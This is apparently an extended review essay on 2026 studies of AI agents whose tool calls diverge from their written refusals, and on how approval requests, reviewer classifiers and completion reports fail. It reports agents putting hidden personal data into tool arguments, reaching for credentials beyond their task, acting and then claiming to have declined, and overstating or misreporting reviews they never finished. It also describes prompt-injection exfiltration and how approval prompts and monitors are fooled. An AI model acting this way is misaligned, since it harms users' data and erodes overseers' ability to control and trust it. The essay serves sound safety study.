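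Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the problem but argue that the call is itself the violation, because in a real system the query reaches the data source the moment it runs. This is a fair point for a hospital, where staff are not supposed to open a patient's file without a reason. It is weaker for a mock tool with no login, because a real records system would usually check the user's permissions before returning anything. The headline count also treats forbidden lookups and document exports alike, but the difference matters because a model does not need to export a document to see what is in it.

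They also point out that 167 of the 219 contradictions under the safety prompt involved a single forbidden call, which they find hard to explain as exploration. But if the model were innocently exploring, we would expect it to look once and then refuse.

Some other sessions are harder to excuse because GPT-5.2 replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values, such as social security numbers, dates of birth and login credentials, into the arguments of a tool call. (Arguments are the details a model fills in when it makes a call, like the recipient and subject of an email.) Whoever ran the tool would have received the data the user could not see. Looking first cannot explain this, because the model itself wrote the values into the call. The paper does not count these cases separately, so they may be rare.

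Claude failed in a different way. In one session it identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Access controls blocked the attempt in that session, but the same calls would have gone through in the sessions where the researchers had switched enforcement off. Claude had some reason to expect an outside check, because every model's instructions mentioned what to do if the software denied a call. A keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe sessions in this category, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

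### The same request with and without tools

A cleaner test would give the model no data before it replies. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) came close to this. The team wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched groups of three: a request in ordinary chat, a version for a model with tools, and a tool version with added pressure. The models could emit tool calls, but no program ran them, so no model received any data before it finished replying.

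The main measure, conditioned divergence, takes the harmful requests that a model refused in chat and gives the share for which the same model made an unsafe call once it had tools. It excludes requests the model accepted in chat, so a low refusal rate can't distort the result. Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests (75%) in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289 (52%).

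| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Of those, unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Neither a model's size nor its refusal rate in chat predicted how it would do with tools. Pressure made little difference in three of the five models, so trick prompts are not the main cause of the divergence. A safety prompt reduced the divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Command R's low figure is partly due to how rarely it used tools. It called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call on a harmful request was unsafe.

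This experiment compares two separate replies, so it mostly shows that refusals fail to carry over from one to the other, and less often that a model contradicts itself within one reply. The paper prints two replies in which the text contradicts the tool call. In one, Gemma declined to pull a patient's file "quietly" and asked for the patient's ID number, but in the same turn called the tool with a made-up ID and requested protected health information. In the other, it wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the log recorded a real call for a restricted legal file.

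Gemma's second call may have been an illustration. If so, the software treated an example as a command, much as a renderer turns a written URL into a request. The invented ID would probably have failed in a real hospital system. Even so, the refusal is still an unreliable guide to what the program received.

However, Gupta and colleagues changed two things at once. Their chat prompts never mentioned tools, and their tool prompts named specific ones, so the wording might account for some of the difference. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each harmful request the same and changed the surrounding instructions. They tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents.

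Describing the model as an autonomous agent had little effect on refusals by itself. Showing it the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in prose. Telling them to act lowered refusals further. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 55% when shown the tools and 10% when told to act. Gemma-4-12B, the least affected, went from 94% to 87% and then 78%. All eight models refused most of the requests in chat, and seven refused about 90% or more, so no one could have predicted from the chat results which models would keep refusing.

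These figures also have a measurement problem, because a judge model decided whether a chat reply was a refusal, while software looked for particular calls in the tool conditions. Rodríguez and colleagues concede that differences in scoring and wording may explain part of the gap, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole drop from 94% to 10%.

### Refusals written alongside the call

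In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) looked for refusals in the same turn as a tool call. They gave seven small open models a link to a web page and a harmful task to carry out using the page. The only tool fetched the page. When a model made the call, it had the address and the request but none of the page's content.

The models made 1,274 such calls, and 33.6% of them came with a written refusal in the same turn. GPT-4o labeled the text, counting it as a refusal only when the model objected on grounds of harm, not when it said it lacked some ability. The total includes calls with no accompanying text, so the share would be higher among turns that contained any. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral-7B, which made only 23 calls, to 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

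Since the tool only reads a page, the call did no damage by itself, and a model might reasonably open a page to check what it is. More troubling, Mistral-Nemo gave a harmful answer 86.8% of the time after fetching the page. That figure and the 46.6% of calls that came with a refusal add up to 133.4%, so in at least a third of its calls, the model refused in writing, fetched the page and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Under a stricter definition of harm, which the paper also reports, the share is still about a quarter.

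Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. It called the tool on only 8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67% of them, nearly all drawn from its training. An evaluation of tool calls alone would have rated it the safest of the seven, even though its written answers were more harmful than those of most of the others.

### Newer models and tools that change things

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial systems, and many of the tools only looked things up. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The makers of these three have since released newer models, but these are the most recent commercial models in this group of studies.

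Each request was an ordinary, non-malicious task with one flaw that should have made the agent stop, such as a missing detail, two conflicting instructions or a broken safety check. The researchers paired each flawed task with a sound version of the same task, so that an agent could not do well by refusing everything. About half of the 263 pairs involved changing something in a simulated environment, such as sending an email, deleting a file or moving money.

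On the flawed versions, the agents held back and said so 60% of the time. In 20% of runs they went ahead without objecting, and in 18% they stopped without a clear explanation. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then wrote as though it had declined, which Liu and colleagues call *post-hoc abstention*. On tasks that involved a change, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each did this in about one in ten runs, or roughly a dozen. OpenAI's models accounted for 59 of the 115 cases, more than their share of the models tested.

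In many of these cases, the models seem to have acted in the wrong order. Seven models canceled a flight and only then noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A traveler who read the final message would learn of the problem, but only after losing the original seat. In worse cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and still sent $500 transfers.

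The models refused flawed tasks that involved a change, such as moving money, about as often as flawed tasks that asked only for information, such as writing a report. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, classed 63% of replies to the first kind as refusals and 62% of replies to the second, although a person might be expected to take more care with the first. Each model attempted each task once, so the figures for single models are rough. Still, they suggest that outright contradiction is fairly uncommon when the user means no harm, but that it does occur with tools whose effects are hard to reverse.

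### What goes wrong inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mainly rewards good text, and that a model chooses its tool calls through a partly separate process that the training doesn't fully affect. They present this as a hypothesis because they studied only behavior. Three of the groups that worked with open models also examined the models' internal workings.

A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for harmful requests (μ₁) and for harmless ones (μ₀), then divide the difference μ₁ − μ₀ by its length to get a direction r. A new prompt with activations x gets the score x · r, which is high if the prompt resembles the harmful requests.

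Gupta and colleagues call this score a refusal signal because earlier research had linked such a direction to refusals in chat. The score was lower when models had tools in four of the five models they tested. A low score predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an accuracy measure of 0.76 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test whether the weak signal was the whole cause, the researchers took each request with tools and overwrote its score with the score from the matching chat request. This removed 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further removed nearly all unsafe calls only at levels that also stopped most useful calls or turned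 the output into gibberish.

The "refusal signal" may be misnamed for some of these models. When the researchers deleted the direction, Qwen and Gemma refused more often in chat, but they should have refused less if it drives refusals. Nawal and colleagues also got mixed results when they adjusted their seven models along a direction learned from refusals in chat. Compared with adjusting along a random direction, this changed how often four of the models called the tool, from 71 percentage points less in Mistral-Nemo to 12 more in Qwen2.5-7B.

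Rodríguez and colleagues calculated their score the same way but called it a harm signal. A direction learned from chat could still separate harmful from harmless requests when the model had tools, so the harm signal was still present. However, most models refused even requests with low harm scores in chat, while with tools they refused only when the score was considerably higher. Among the third of requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

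A higher threshold would also explain why the repair by Gupta and colleagues worked so poorly, because a score high enough for a refusal in chat may not be high enough with tools. The two papers disagree about whether tools weaken this signal in particular. Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shift a model's activations in many directions, and no more in this one than in others picked at random. Their account fits the evidence better, but they don't explain where the higher threshold comes from and can't tell which stage of training produced it. Both groups also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. Many current agents reason before they act, which might narrow the gap or, as the case of Claude's passwords suggests, supply an excuse.

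### Training on written refusals

If a wholly separate process produced tool calls, teaching a model to refuse in text should leave its calls unchanged. Nawal and colleagues tested this by training each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

The lesson carried over to tool calls in three models. The share of harmful requests on which Llama-3.1-8B called the tool fell from 70% to 51%. Hermes-3 fell from 84% to 30%, and Mistral-Nemo from 90% to 28%. All three still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also improved, from 64% to 28%, but lost about a fifth of its useful calls.

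The other three runs failed. Two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat calls, which raised its call rate on harmful requests from 70% to 99%. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe, once per model, and treat the experiment as a pilot. The failures look more like damage from the recipe than evidence about refusals. The successes rule out the strongest version of the separate-process idea, at least for those models, but even the best of those models fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

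### Leaks behind an ordinary summary

A model can also write a helpful reply, with no refusal, while acting against the user. Four eBay researchers studied this case in February in *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). A user asked an agent to summarize a web page that contained planted instructions to send private data to another address. The agent's software automatically fetched the page, including parts that a human reader would never see. The agent had a secret in its context and a tool for making web requests.

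The researchers ran the server at that address, so they could detect leaks directly instead of inferring them from what the agent wrote. Of 480 runs, 423 (88%) sent a request to it. In 120 runs with clean pages, none did. The final text looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, or about 400 runs. In these, the user got a summary of the page and no hint of anything else. The 95% is a little less certain than the 88%, because Lan and colleagues define their other measures with formulas but do not explain how they judged the text harmless. It is still plausible, since the planted instructions gave the agent no reason to mention the request.

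They then compared defenses on one simple version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
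| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The first three defenses rely on the model to ignore the planted text. The tags had no effect, and even with the warning added, more than half of the attacks worked. The clearest result in the table is for the list of approved domains, where the agent tried to send the data every time and the software blocked every attempt.

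The last two rows are harder to explain. A filter that inspects a request after the model has written it should not affect how often the model tries, yet the attempts fell to 23% and to zero. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the data in another form or avoided strings that the filter would catch. But rewritten data should have reached the server, and none did. They also don't say how the model would have known about the second filter, which that row doesn't test because there were no attempts to block.

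Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking calls in software. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced the share of sessions in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, possibly because they got no sign of the block until they attempted one.

The conditions in the eBay experiment favored the attacker. Lan and colleagues tested only one model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave it almost no safety instructions and put the secret directly in its context. They argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more faithfully and use tools more reliably, but they didn't test any. Developers have also trained commercial models to resist planted instructions. The 88% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in any commercial product.

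The test of approved domains favored the defender because the researchers chose an attacking address that no company would have approved. The EchoLeak attack, by contrast, went through a service already on Microsoft's approved list. The researchers warn about this weakness, but they also reject asking users to approve every request, since few could tell a legitimate request from a malicious one. The difference they found between instructing a model and restricting its network access is the result most likely to hold for other models, because a blocked request fails however capable the model is.

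## Approval requests that describe the action wrongly

Many products put a person between a tool call and its effect. An *approval request* is a message asking someone to permit an action before the agent takes it. The step usually runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as emailing the sales report to a colleague.
2. The interface shows the user a description of the call.
3. The user approves or refuses.
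4. If the user approves, a program carries out the call.

The user decides whether to approve a tool call by reading its description, but the program runs the call itself. If the two differ, the program performs an action the user did not approve.

Current coding agents usually write the descriptions in their own approval requests, according to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026). Planted text that takes over the agent can therefore also shape what the user reads. Some products show the raw command instead, which is accurate but may tell the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

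### The dispute over informed approval

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that several coding assistants displayed one action in an approval request and then performed another. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw in their products.

The clearest record comes from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Wiz reported misleading approval requests to six vendors in early 2026 and published its findings in July. According to Wiz's *GhostApproval*, Amazon Web Services, Cursor and Google fixed the problem promptly. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* names Augment and Windsurf as the two vendors that acknowledged the report and then stopped responding. Anthropic replied that the scenario was "outside our threat model", meaning that Claude Code should not be expected to withstand it.

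Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and then approves an edit in it is responsible for that decision. This argument has some merit, because Claude Code asks at the start whether the user trusts the files, and a developer who opens a stranger's project in any programming tool takes a risk that the toolmaker can't fully remove.

Wiz answered that human review "only works if the loop provides accurate information", according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*. Wiz added that in several cases the agent had identified the dangerous target in its reasoning, but the approval request did not show it to the user.

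The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic also told SecurityWeek that it had added protections against such attacks before Wiz's report. But it rejected the label of vulnerability, and with it the responsibility. Weng notes that the vendors who received an earlier report of forged approval requests also placed them outside their threat models. VentureBeat looked at four other disclosures about Claude and concluded that Anthropic "treats the user's trust decision as the security boundary".

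But Anthropic has accepted responsibility for misleading consent before. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) lists a flaw that was entirely in the wording. The startup question about trusting a folder did not make clear that answering yes let Claude Code run files there without asking again, and Anthropic rewrote it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also describes three reports of code that ran before the user had answered that question, which the company fixed by making Claude Code wait for the answer.

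Anthropic's position seems to be that it is responsible for everything up to the user's approval, including the wording of the question, and the user is responsible for what follows. This would be easier to defend if Claude Code asked only once. But it asks again about a particular edit, and a user will reasonably assume the second question is about the edit on the screen, so Wiz has the better argument on this point.

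### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

Weng, a researcher at Bournemouth University, proposed a name and a definition for what the vendors were arguing about. A system has *Consent Integrity* if it meets four conditions for every consequential action *A*:

1. *Truthful rendering*: a trusted program outside the agent, the mediator, computes the description *R(A)* from the action itself and not from anything the agent wrote about it.
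2. *Faithfulness*: *R(A)* includes every fact that matters for security, even if someone has disguised the command. These facts are network connections and their destinations, running code from the network, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project.
3. *Trusted path*: the description reaches the user, and the answer comes back, through a channel that the agent cannot draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
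4. *Binding to execution*: no other action can run under the consent that the user gave for *R(A)*.

Each condition prevents a different problem. A mediator could compute its description without falsifying anything and still omit the address that receives the data, which would violate only the faithfulness condition. Without the binding condition, an agent could get approval for a harmless command and then substitute another.

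The idea comes from digital signatures. A signature covers the bytes of a file, but the signer reads the file as software displays it, so software that displays it misleadingly can obtain a signature on terms the signer never saw. Security researchers call the remedy *What You See Is What You Sign*, meaning that the display must match the content that the person signs. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, put this into practice. A protected chip sends the transaction details straight to the device's own screen, so malicious software on the computer can't alter them.

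An agent is harder to handle than a wallet for two reasons. First, a wallet can rely on its own chip, which holds the exact transaction, instead of the computer. With an agent, the component that normally explains the action to the user is the one under attack, so the explanation has to come from an outside program that sees only the action. Second, that program has to work out what the action means. A transaction is easy to decode into an amount and a recipient, but an agent's command reaches the operating system as a low-level event, such as starting a program or writing a file, and an attacker may have disguised its purpose.

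No program can decode every command, so Weng settles for a weaker guarantee. The mediator reports every relevant fact it can establish and applies the label *uninspectable* to anything it can't classify. It must never present a dangerous action as safe.

Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyzes commands, writes the descriptions and ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the approved action. It assumes two requirements without implementing them: the trusted path, and total mediation, which means that the agent can act only through the mediator. Total mediation is not one of the four conditions, but truthful rendering and binding depend on it, because the mediator cannot describe or stop an action that bypasses it. The tests, which used no commercial agents, measure how well the prototype describes the commands it receives, but not whether a hostile agent could get around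 it.

### A hundred commands a day

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections compiled by others, one of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs and one of examples of normal use. The percentages for a named danger are calculated from the published counts and totals.

| What the prototype did | 1,330 catalogued abuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user and named a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
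| Asked the user and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command through without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Someone issuing 100 ordinary commands a day would get about 96 approval requests, or one every five minutes over an eight-hour day. About nine would name a specific danger. The other 87 would mean only that the mediator could not tell what the command did.

Those 87 requests would also do little to help users spot an attack. The prototype marked ordinary commands uninspectable more often than it marked abuses that way, so the label gives users no particular reason to refuse. A named danger is better evidence of an attack, but fewer than a third of the abuses came with one.

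A real developer would probably see fewer requests. The ordinary commands came from a guide to 6,503 tools, many of them obscure, while most people use the same few tools repeatedly. The prototype usually marked a command uninspectable because the command's tool wasn't on its list of trusted tools. A company could add the tools its staff use every day to that list.

However, a longer list of trusted tools would let more abuses through, because every abuse that passed silently went through a trusted tool. Weng considers it the central finding that a mediator that only examines commands from outside can trade missed abuses for needless questions but can't eliminate both.

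The 10.0% is less serious than it sounds. Of the 133 abuses that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote project files that could do harm only if a later step used them, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of the catalogue, exploited capabilities that the analyzer didn't recognize in trusted tools. The prototype let through none of the 22 attacks in a separate set that Weng built, but Weng advises readers to trust the 10.0% instead, because the same person wrote the attacks and the analyzer.

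### Whether people understand an accurate description

Consent Integrity guarantees an accurate description, but Weng leaves open whether anyone would understand it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, focusing on actions that look harmless by themselves. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient in the request are correct, but only the earlier steps show that sending the file would break the user's rule.

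Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request and decided on six safe and six unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
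| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer unsafe requests when the request described the pending action accurately, but they still approved more than four in ten. Adding the history reduced that share further. Spelling out the consequence as well lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this effect is uncertain, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The clearest request took about twice as long to answer as the short one. At 96 requests a day, that would be about 53 minutes instead of 26.

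People would probably do worse at work than the volunteers did in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe and gave them good reason to be suspicious. When Anthropic's paid testers met a single dangerous command among routine ones, they usually approved it.

An approval request that spells out an action's consequence also needs a source for that information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and traces which files came from which data. In a separate test, it caught 89.2% of 120 violations. The violations it missed would never have appeared on a reviewer's screen, however well someone had designed the request.

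### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to approval requests as they see more of them, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. In March 2026 it reported that users approved 93% of requests, and in August it reported 97%, without explaining the change. Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*).

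Most permission requests are for routine commands, so a comparison within Claude Code is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't agree to everything the agent shows them, though they may just have stronger opinions about plans.

Many users have stopped the requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of its 290 reports.

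Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust. This matters for products that remember approvals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve a type of action for a whole session, so an approval given out of fatigue also covers later actions of that type.

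Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how closely they reviewed the code their agents generated and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% of all the developers often approved this way. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

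Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear about more problems and to approve more requests. The developers reported their own habits, and few people would exaggerate how careless they are, but the sample doesn't represent the profession.

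Reviewers can also become less careful about checking the code itself. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they commented 22% less on the code. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so generally looser standards can't explain the rise.

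### Classifiers that approve automatically

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon have responded by letting a model answer most of the requests. In Anthropic's version, a fast filter gives a yes or no on each action, leaning toward blocking, and a slower check then reasons about the actions it flags. Anthropic published the error rates for both.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
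|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

For someone issuing 100 harmless commands a day, the filter alone would wrongly stop eight or nine a day, while the full system would wrongly stop about two in a working week. However, the full system misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the filter alone. The test included only 52 such actions, so the difference is about five missed actions.

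Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the system with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the changes. On a set of unseen attacks, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

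The experiment with paid testers also suggests how much a person adds to such a classifier. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

OpenAI's Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asks for approval only when a command needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and the other three reached the user. In tests on artificial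 cases, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of actions prompted by planted instructions. Adding deletion and tampering to the second test raised the miss rate to 9.8%, mostly because the reviewer rated the actions as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed with that rating.

Kiro's reviewer handled about 97% of the actions it received without asking the user. Giri and Raina give no error rates, so it's unclear how often the reviewer was right. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates aren't comparable because each company chose its own set of dangerous actions.

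An automatic reviewer's judgment also depends on what it reads. Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's prose, so it judges the command itself, much as truthful rendering requires. Codex's reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intent could still produce a request that looks harmless, and that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

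A classifier may identify a harmful action correctly and still approve it if it defers to the user's wishes. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent out login credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. By August, Anthropic had included data theft in a category of actions that its classifier should never approve, whoever asks.

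Neither company promises that its reviewer will catch everything. According to one researcher's paraphrase, reported in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience and "not a security guarantee". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Approval also falls back to people when the classifier keeps blocking actions. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Kiro does so after three in a row and includes the reason in its request. Someone who sees three requests in 10,000 actions may well read them more carefully than someone who sees 96 a day, but none of the three companies has published a test of this.

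## Summaries and reports that replace the full record

Most people learn what an agent did from a summary the agent wrote itself. Suppose the agent that prepared the sales report ends by saying that it checked every regional file. The user will probably forward the report without opening those files, and another agent that picks up the work next week may accept that claim without checking them either.

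The same thing happens with the shortened reasoning that some products display, the notes an agent writes for itself to use later, and the notifications a phone generates from other people's messages.

### Completion reports

A *completion report* is an agent's own account of what it did, given at the end of a task. AI companies now test how often these accounts are false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about the June system card. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of that card, describes a review of 886 internal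 sessions in which the recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Independent tests give much higher rates. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five large review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, compares the agent's final account with the files whose contents reached it. It counts a file as read if the agent received even one line that appears only in that file. All the material fitted within each model's limits, and nothing in the task was broken, but the agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

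The table groups those incomplete runs by what the agent told the user. The percentages in the GPT-5.6 and open-weight rows are calculated from pooled published counts.

| Model | Runs with a file unread | Of those, admitted the gap | Of those, did not mention it | Of those, claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
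| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 73% | 6% | 45% | 48% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Four open-weight models | 61% | 25% | 14% | 61% |

Grok disclosed the gaps in its review about as often as Fable 5 did, and otherwise tended to leave them out rather than make false claims about them. Counting only explicit false claims would therefore make Grok look like the most honest model by far. Every agent had instructions to explain how it scoped the review, so it is hard to excuse these omissions as brevity.

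The false claims also concealed worse work. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had at least opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was partial.

These rates shouldn't be generalized to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they refined them mainly against Claude Opus. These choices probably explain much of the difference between the 4.6% in Anthropic's test of Fable 5 and the 39 false claims the same model made in 100 runs here.

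*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for ordinary work. It examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. The paper's accuracy figures for its detector imply that a smaller share of individual claims, about one in five, was unfaithful.

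Few of these reports described invented work. The team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user's challenge, and in 69% of them the agent had overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another called a live service "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A reviewer who looked for passing tests or a healthy service would not have caught either error. After a user objected, resolving the problem typically took three more messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time, so the main harm comes from claims nobody challenges. The developers had volunteered to log their sessions publicly, and company projects may differ.

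Shorter coding jobs produce fewer false reports. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls, and the whole study confirmed only 13 overclaims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen agent setups small repositories with a tempting shortcut. Most setups had no run, out of 12, in which they took the shortcut and still reported the job as done. These tasks are quick to finish properly. Smyth and colleagues expect false reports to concentrate in slow work that is easy to claim as done, such as reading a hundred dull files. Failure also makes false reports more likely. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents claimed success on fake evidence in 26% of failed runs.

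### Error, omission and deception

A false report may be an honest error. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages and tested it themselves, while the researchers kept separate hidden tests. In 713 stages that immediately followed a failed stage, the agents' own tests passed at the end, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. An agent that reported "all tests pass" after a stage that failed the hidden tests would have been right about its own tests but misled the user.

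An omission leaves out something the reader needs. Deception requires that the model had the true information and gave a different account so that the reader would believe it. The OverclaimBench results meet part of this definition, because the agent's tool calls recorded which files it had opened, but Smyth and colleagues deliberately infer nothing about intent.

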